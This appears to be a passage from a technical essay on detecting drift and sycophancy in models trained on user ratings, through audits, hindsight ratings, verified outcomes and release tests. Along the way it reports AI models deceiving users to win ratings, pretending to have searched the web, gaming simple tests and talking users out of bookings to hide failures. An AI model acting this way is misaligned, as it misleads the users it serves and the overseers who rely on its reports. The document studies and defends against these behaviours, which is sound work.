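These experiments are better evidence for the stabilising effect of reference data than for the effect of changing preferences. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs each round, and at most 18% over the whole run, so the initial preference could explain most of the takeover.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether a developer could save money by choosing the reference data carefully. They aimed to keep each of four expensive subjects at 8% or more of the output. An even mix of all ten subjects failed when it made up half of the training data: the four subjects were at 6–8%, all below the target. A mix weighted towards the subjects at risk met the target when it made up only a third of the training data. It cost 7% more than the failed mix, but a third less than an even mix large enough to succeed.

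## Checks that do not depend on the feedback

Mixing in reference data can limit drift, but it doesn't show a developer whether drift has happened. Ratings can't show this either. Over many ratings the random errors average out, so the change in average approval from one version to the next is

$$\Delta \bar f = \Delta \bar u + \Delta \bar b$$

where *u* is how well the outputs serve the intent and *b* is the raters' bias. If approval rises by 3 points, the model may have improved by 3 points, or it may have become 2 points worse while the bias grew by 5. Collecting more ratings can't separate the two terms. Nor does it help to keep some ratings out of training and use them as a test, because they contain the same bias, as in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

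Suppose auditors also judge the outputs, with their own bias *c*. The gap between the users' average and the auditors' average then changes by Δ*b* − Δ*c*. If the auditors' bias stays constant, any change in the gap is a change in the users' bias. A biased check can therefore still detect drift, as long as its errors don't move together with the users' errors. Different raters can provide this independence, as can information that users lacked or a judgement made later, when the consequences are known.

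### Random audit samples

For an audit sample, the developer picks outputs at random from everything the model produced, including outputs nobody rated, and has people judge them carefully. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the audit needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

judgements. For a rate near 5% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 1,825. At five minutes each, they take 152 hours, or nearly four weeks of one person's work. The number is almost the same whether the product gives a hundred thousand answers a week or a hundred million. A margin of two points needs only about 460 judgements, while half a point needs about 7,300.

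Comparing two versions takes more judgements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, the developer needs about 8,200 judgements of each version. Rare harms are even harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. A sample of 1,825 conversations would contain 1.4 of these on average, and about a quarter of samples that size would contain none.

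An AI grader can read far more conversations than a person can. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader detected sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Few manual audits would be large enough to show such differences between topics.

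The grader's mistakes matter most when the problem is uncommon. Suppose 5% of answers are faulty, and a grader catches 80% of them but also flags 3% of the good ones. It then flags 6.85% of all answers, and more than 40% of those flags are wrong. A developer can correct for this by having people judge a random subset of answers, but has to repeat this for each new version of the model, which may make new kinds of mistakes.

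### Ratings after the consequences are known

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and a purchase is worth +1 if the set is 8K and −1 if it isn't. If the shopper thinks a set has a 20% chance of being 8K, its expected value is −0.6. If a chatbot falsely says the set is 8K and the shopper becomes 90% sure, the expected value rises to +0.8. When the television arrives, it is still worth −1. The false claim can improve a rating given at the end of the chat, but not one given after delivery.

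*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people and two versions of a small Llama model. Both had learned from a simulated shopper's choices between conversations. For the first version, labelled RLHF here, the shopper chose as soon as the conversations ended. For the second, the shopper first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

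Each human participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about products whose details were hidden. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate choices (RLHF) | Trained on choices after the outcome (RLHS) |
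|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots equally good. For the RLHF version, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

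The size of the difference may not carry over to ordinary products. The study used only ten scenarios with pre-written replies, and the outcome was a single clear fact that buyers learned within minutes. The consequences of advice about a job or a marriage may take months to appear, and the advice may be only one of many causes. Users never notice some consequences, as with the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and stayed satisfied. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which gives users time to regret a decision but still relies on how satisfied they say they are.

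### Verified outcomes

For some tasks, a developer can check the result without asking anyone, for example by running a program's tests or looking for the reservation in an airline's database. Kongsilp's shopping models kept most of their gains for a year when the true outcome determined what they learned from, which is evidence that such checks can guide training reliably over time.

The developer still has to choose what to count. A check for false confirmations would catch an assistant that claims a failed booking worked, but it would miss the simulated assistant that learned to talk users out of travelling after an AI filter removed its more obvious lies. That behavior would lower the share of all requests that end in a booking. As with Composer's broken tool calls, the total has to include requests the assistant never attempted. Counting bookings would still miss a reservation made for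 the wrong day.

Simulated customers can reveal some failures before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, used them to test a customer-service agent. Batches of 100 simulated conversations ran in under ten minutes and revealed failed tool calls. But tools that would change real records returned invented responses, so these runs couldn't show what would happen to a customer's account. Nubank still relies on outcomes for real customers to decide what to deploy.

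### Help for raters

Expert time is the main cost of an audit, so developers may want an AI to help, for instance by writing critiques that point out possible faults. Whether help raises accuracy depends on how often the helper is right. Let *c* be that share, *g* the rater's gain in accuracy when the helper is right, and *l* the loss when it is wrong. The overall change is

$$c\,g - (1-c)\,l$$

In Shi and colleagues' data, showing candidate answers from Sonnet was associated with a gain of 7.3 points on questions Sonnet got right and a loss of 16.1 points on the others. At those rates, showing the answers would help overall only if Sonnet were right more than 69% of the time. For Gemini's partial answers, the threshold would be 56%. These figures are rough because the comparisons were observational.

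An audit has to find the model's errors, so higher overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong. If auditors catch 70% of the errors unaided but only 50% with a helper that makes similar mistakes, the measured error rate drops from 3.5% to 2.5%, and the assistant seems to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

Fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study did better with search results and quotations than with an AI's verdict. So a critique with an input that crashes the program is probably safer than one with only a claim that the program is unreliable, because the auditor can run the input. But if the critic finds nothing, the auditor may check less carefully. A cautious developer would have auditors record a judgement before and after seeing the critique, and have them judge a random part of the sample without one.

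### Tests that can block a release

Checks have little effect if a company can release a model that fails them. Before the GPT-4o update, the tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while the company used measures of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. In May 2025, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would act on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good, and would sometimes run an opt-in trial before release for users who wanted to comment.

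In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. The case doesn't show that the same process would stop a model that was merely too agreeable. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the decision but objected that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

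A common test of sycophancy measures how often a model abandons a right answer under pressure. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the model answers a question and then faces objections at four levels of strength, from simple disagreement to a citation. If it answers 200 questions correctly and then abandons 30 of those answers, the rate is 15%. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly, so a release test should also measure how often a model corrects a wrong answer.

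Small details of such tests can change which of two models looks more sycophantic. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined SycEval, the benchmark on which that test is based, and found that models gave in at different rates depending on where the prompt placed an instruction about answer format. A developer should therefore try several templates before blocking or approving a model over a small difference.

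Developers also use ratings to find test cases. Anthropic took conversations that users had shared through the thumbs buttons and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave part of each conversation to a new model as if that model had written the earlier replies, then graded what it wrote next. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that much else changed between the models, so it can't attribute the improvement to its new training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of hallucinations on cases that users flagged. These tests use ratings to find problems and don't treat approval as the goal, but they can't include errors that no user noticed.

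Replaying a random sample of past conversations avoids that gap. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to a randomly chosen user message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had predicted the direction 84% of the time. An older test built from difficult prompts covered only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For that content, the new method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test.

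Predicting the size of a change was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. It also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of one deceptive behaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. The real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and live systems, which better engineering could reduce. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably still be missing from a sample of one million.

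The same study partly answers Jackson's objection. Replaying public WildChat conversations instead of private ones raised the typical error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.4. Outsiders could therefore run a less accurate version of the test if they had access to the model before release.

If a fault gets past these tests, the developer needs an earlier version ready to restore. Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o took about a day. The developer also has to set aside the ratings that people gave the faulty version, so that the next training run doesn't use them.

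### Objections to independent checks

Han and colleagues' complaint that experts impose their own preferences also applies to auditors. An auditor might mark down a cheerful answer for its tone. The audit form can separate questions of fact, such as whether the price was right, from questions of style, and the developer can leave style out of the rules for stopping. Some auditors could also be ordinary users who have enough time and can see the records.

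This works less well for personal advice. Anthropic says it is still an open question what good guidance from an AI looks like, and its measure of sycophancy already assumes part of an answer, for example that the model should be willing to push back. If users and auditors disagree about a reply to someone whose marriage is failing, the disagreement is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the users are wrong.

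Few tasks have outcomes a computer can verify, but those that do can show how far ratings overstate success. For example, a developer might find that 10% of users' thumbs-ups on bookings went to bookings that had failed. The figure may be quite different for restaurant advice, where nothing records a failure.

The hardest objection to answer is that a model can learn to game a check once training rewards passing it. In Wen and colleagues' study, the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were no more correct. Keeping audit results out of the training data helps, but using them to choose between versions also makes the check less independent. Suppose a developer audits 20 versions, using 1,825 judgements for each, and releases the one with the lowest measured error rate. If every version has a true error rate of 5%, the chosen one will show a rate of about 4% by luck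 alone. Auditing the chosen version again on a fresh sample removes this bias.

Another precaution is to look for the same improvement in ordinary use. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026, reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5. In targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The drop in real use makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to pass the tests, although OpenAI made both measurements.

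### A monitoring plan for a booking assistant

A hypothetical travel assistant handles 100,000 booking requests a week, and its developer retrains it every week on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and follow-up messages. The developer keeps one older version frozen and sends it a random 5% of requests. Comparing the two versions in the same week matters because behaviour can change without retraining. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain some of this.

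For each request, the service logs the conversation, the model version, every tool call and its result, and any rating. It also logs whether it asked for a rating, the probability of asking, and any example that training discards.

Each week, auditors judge 460 random requests handled by each version, without knowing which version handled them or how the user rated them. At five minutes per request, this is full-time work for two people. The auditors also rejudge a few conversations from earlier months to check that their standards haven't changed. The developer compares the assistant's claims with the airlines' records for every request, and asks 2,000 customers of each version for a rating after their trip. If a tenth of them reply, that gives 200 ratings per version.

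| Measure | Pause training if the current version |
|---|---|
| Audited errors, over four weeks | is worse than the frozen one by more than 1.4 points |
| Requests that end in a booking | is lower by more than 1.4 points |
| Claimed bookings that don't exist | exceeds 0.5% of requests |
| Ratings after the trip, from 1 to 5 | is lower by more than 0.3 |
| Right answers abandoned under pressure, before release | is worse by more than 4 points on two different templates |
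| Testers' objections | has a fault that two testers reported independently |

For audited errors, bookings and later ratings, each limit is roughly the difference that chance would exceed one time in 20. This assumes that about 5% of requests contain an error, 60% end in a booking and ratings vary about as much as in the shopping study. Half of those chance differences would favour the new version and raise no alarm, so the three measures together would cause a false alarm in about 7% of independent checks. A pause disrupts little, because the live version keeps running. Rolling back is more disruptive, so the developer does it only if a second sample confirms the problem or if false confirmations exceed their limit. Someone who isn't responsible for the approval rate decides whether to roll back.

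Suppose that in the sixth week approval is 86% for the current version and 82% for the frozen one. False confirmations are rare and the audited error rates are within a point of each other, but 57% of requests end in a booking with the current version, compared with 60% with the frozen one. The approval rate alone would favour the current version. Under the plan, training stops and auditors read 100 of the requests that didn't end in a booking. If they find the assistant discouraging trips whenever the booking tool fails, the developer does three things before training resumes: restores the last version that didn't do this, removes the ratings from those conversations, and starts counting such replies as failures.
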